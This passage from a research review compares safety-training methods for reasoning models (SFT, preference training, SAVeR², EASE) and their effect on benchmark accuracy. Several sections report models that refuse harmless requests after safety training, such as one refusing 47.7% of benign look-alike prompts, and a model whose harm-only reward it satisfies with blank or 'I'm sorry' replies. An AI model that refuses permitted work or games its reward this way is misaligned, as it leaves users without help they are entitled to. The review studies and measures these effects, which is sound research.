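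The R2D-R1 rows allow a more direct comparison of preference training with SFT, because both used the same safety dataset. Both methods lowered reasoning scores, but preference training lowered them less, by 2.5 points versus 3.9 at 7 billion parameters and 2.8 versus 7.8 at 8 billion. The preference-trained models were also at least as safe as the SFT models.

Training on STAR-1 did not lower accuracy on average in Jia and colleagues' experiments, but it lowered accuracy by 17 points in Xie and colleagues'. The two groups used different models, but Jia and colleagues also used a learning rate one-tenth as high, which may explain much of the difference. A lower learning rate is therefore worth trying before a more complicated remedy.

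The most elaborate remedy combines several rewards with protection for reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping both reasoning and answer harmless, making them agree, and offering useful advice when it refuses. They call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns the scores and can make the same mistakes as any other judge, unlike a program that checks a maths answer.

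Their training mixes harmful requests with maths, coding and general problems. If g_s is the gradient of the safety loss and g_r that of the reasoning loss, they replace g_s with

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The formula leaves g_s unchanged when the two gradients agree, and removes the part of g_s that opposes g_r when they conflict. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−0.5, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1). A step along this gradient leaves the reasoning loss unchanged, according to the earlier approximation for forgetting. This protection holds only for small steps and only for skills that the reasoning problems exercise.

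Sun and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill models of three sizes. The safety column averages eight scores, and the general column averages the scores from five tests of maths, coding and knowledge.

| Size | Safety before | Safety after | General before (%) | General after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

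(The paper prints 65.8 for the 14-billion-parameter model's safety before training, but its eight scores average 60.8.)

Average scores did not fall more in smaller models, and the smallest model's average rose. This suggests that safety training need not reduce a compact model's reasoning accuracy. Some models still did worse on individual tests. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 on MMLU. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 also fell on MMLU, from 86.6% to 85.3%.

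It is also unclear how much the gradient correction contributed. The score on MATH-500 was 93.1% with it and 90.6% without it, a difference of about 12 problems, which could be due to chance.

LoRA, reinforcement learning with a preference reward model, and Sun and colleagues' method were all tested on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Xie and colleagues tested rewriting on s1.1-7B instead, and none of the four teams retested Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable even when the model is the same. Before any safety training, the DeepSeek model scored 46.3% on AIME 2024 in Jia and colleagues' tests and 56.7% in Sun and colleagues', a 10-point gap that is larger than most of the effects in dispute.

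### Whether refusal training costs small models more

Ordinary compact assistants seem to lose much less accuracy than reasoning models. Shi, Wang and colleagues argue in *EASE* (AAAI-26) that refusal training especially harms small models because they have little capacity to spare. They measured the effect in three models by running supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful requests paired with direct refusals. The table gives GSM8K scores.

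| Model | Before (%) | Refusal training (%) | EASE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 63.8 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.0 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 70.2 | 66.2 | 69.8 |

In the experiment, reasoning accuracy fell by 0.8 to 4 points after safety training. The experiment included no larger model for comparison, so it can't show that small models lose more accuracy than large ones. Among the models tested, the smallest lost the least. Only the Llama model's loss is larger than sampling error would explain, assuming the scores are independent.

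These losses are much smaller than the 54 points that s1.1-7B lost on GSM8K after DirectRefusal training. A likely reason is that a reasoning model depends on long reasoning, and DirectRefusal's short, fixed thought trains it to abandon this behaviour. An ordinary assistant has less of it to lose.

EASE, Shi and colleagues' method, first teaches a small model to reason about safety using examples generated by a 14-billion-parameter teacher model. It then trains the small model to use that reasoning only for harmful requests that are hard to recognise. On one set of such requests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 42.8% of the time before training, 23.3% after refusal training and 6.9% after EASE. The EASE data also included 1,750 ordinary tasks, whereas the refusal training used only harmful requests. Some of EASE's advantage on GSM8K may therefore come from those tasks.

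Safety reasoning also adds computation when the model runs. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model reasoned about the safety of every request, its average answer to a HellaSwag question grew from 29 tokens to 317. With EASE, the average was 31. On a phone, an answer ten times as long takes more time and power to generate, even if accuracy is the same.

### When a refusal counts as a wrong answer

Benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers, so safety training can lower a model's score without weakening its reasoning. If a model that scored 80% before safety training now refuses a tenth of the questions but is just as accurate on the rest, its score falls to 72%. Refusals are most likely on tests with questions about subjects such as medicine, chemistry or computer security. They are unlikely on word problems about everyday subjects, unless training has made the model refuse almost everything.

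A reward that checks only for harm gives full marks to a blank reply or "I'm sorry", so training on harmful prompts alone can lead a model to refuse harmless requests too. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning. When they used only harmful prompts and a safety reward, the reward soon levelled off near its maximum, the answers became very short, and the model began refusing harmless requests.

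Their solution was to mix in harmless requests, including some that look harmful, and to reward the two kinds differently:

$$r=r_{\text{format}}\times\begin{cases}r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the request is harmful}\\ r_{\text{helpful}} & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

The first factor is 1 if the model gives its reasoning in the required format and 0 otherwise. A refusal can earn a high reward on harmful requests but earns a low one on harmless requests. This design balanced safety and avoiding needless refusals better than a single preference reward for every prompt.

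Results from Sun and colleagues show that safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests even when it still reasons well. On three sets of harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.0 to 96.1. The maths and coding scores given above appear to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, since its safety scores match. That version solved 93% of MATH-500, so testing it only on maths would not have revealed the tenfold rise in needless refusals.

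To tell the two effects apart, a study can label every refusal and compare the checkpoints question by question. With n questions, the fall in the score is

$$S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}=\frac{R}{n}+\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{n}$$

R is the number of questions that the trained model refuses but the earlier checkpoint got right. The two A terms are the numbers of right answers each checkpoint gives on the questions that the trained model answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the earlier checkpoint gets 800 right. After safety training, the model refuses 150, of which the earlier checkpoint had solved 120. On the other 850, the number of right answers falls from 680 to 650. The score drops by 15 percentage points, 12 from refusals and 3 from additional wrong answers.

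The remaining wrong answers may occur because the model has lost the ability to solve the problem or because it has stopped writing out its working. Missing working is a plausible cause of the losses with DirectRefusal, because Cobbe and colleagues' model lost most of its GSM8K accuracy when it gave only the final number. Comparing the length of the working before and after safety training would help show whether this happened. So would starting the model's answer with the first line of a solution and letting it continue. If accuracy then returns to its earlier level, the model can still solve the problems.

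Ouyang and colleagues scored tests such as HellaSwag by the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options. This method cannot detect refusals, so a model can get full marks on a question it would refuse to answer for a user.
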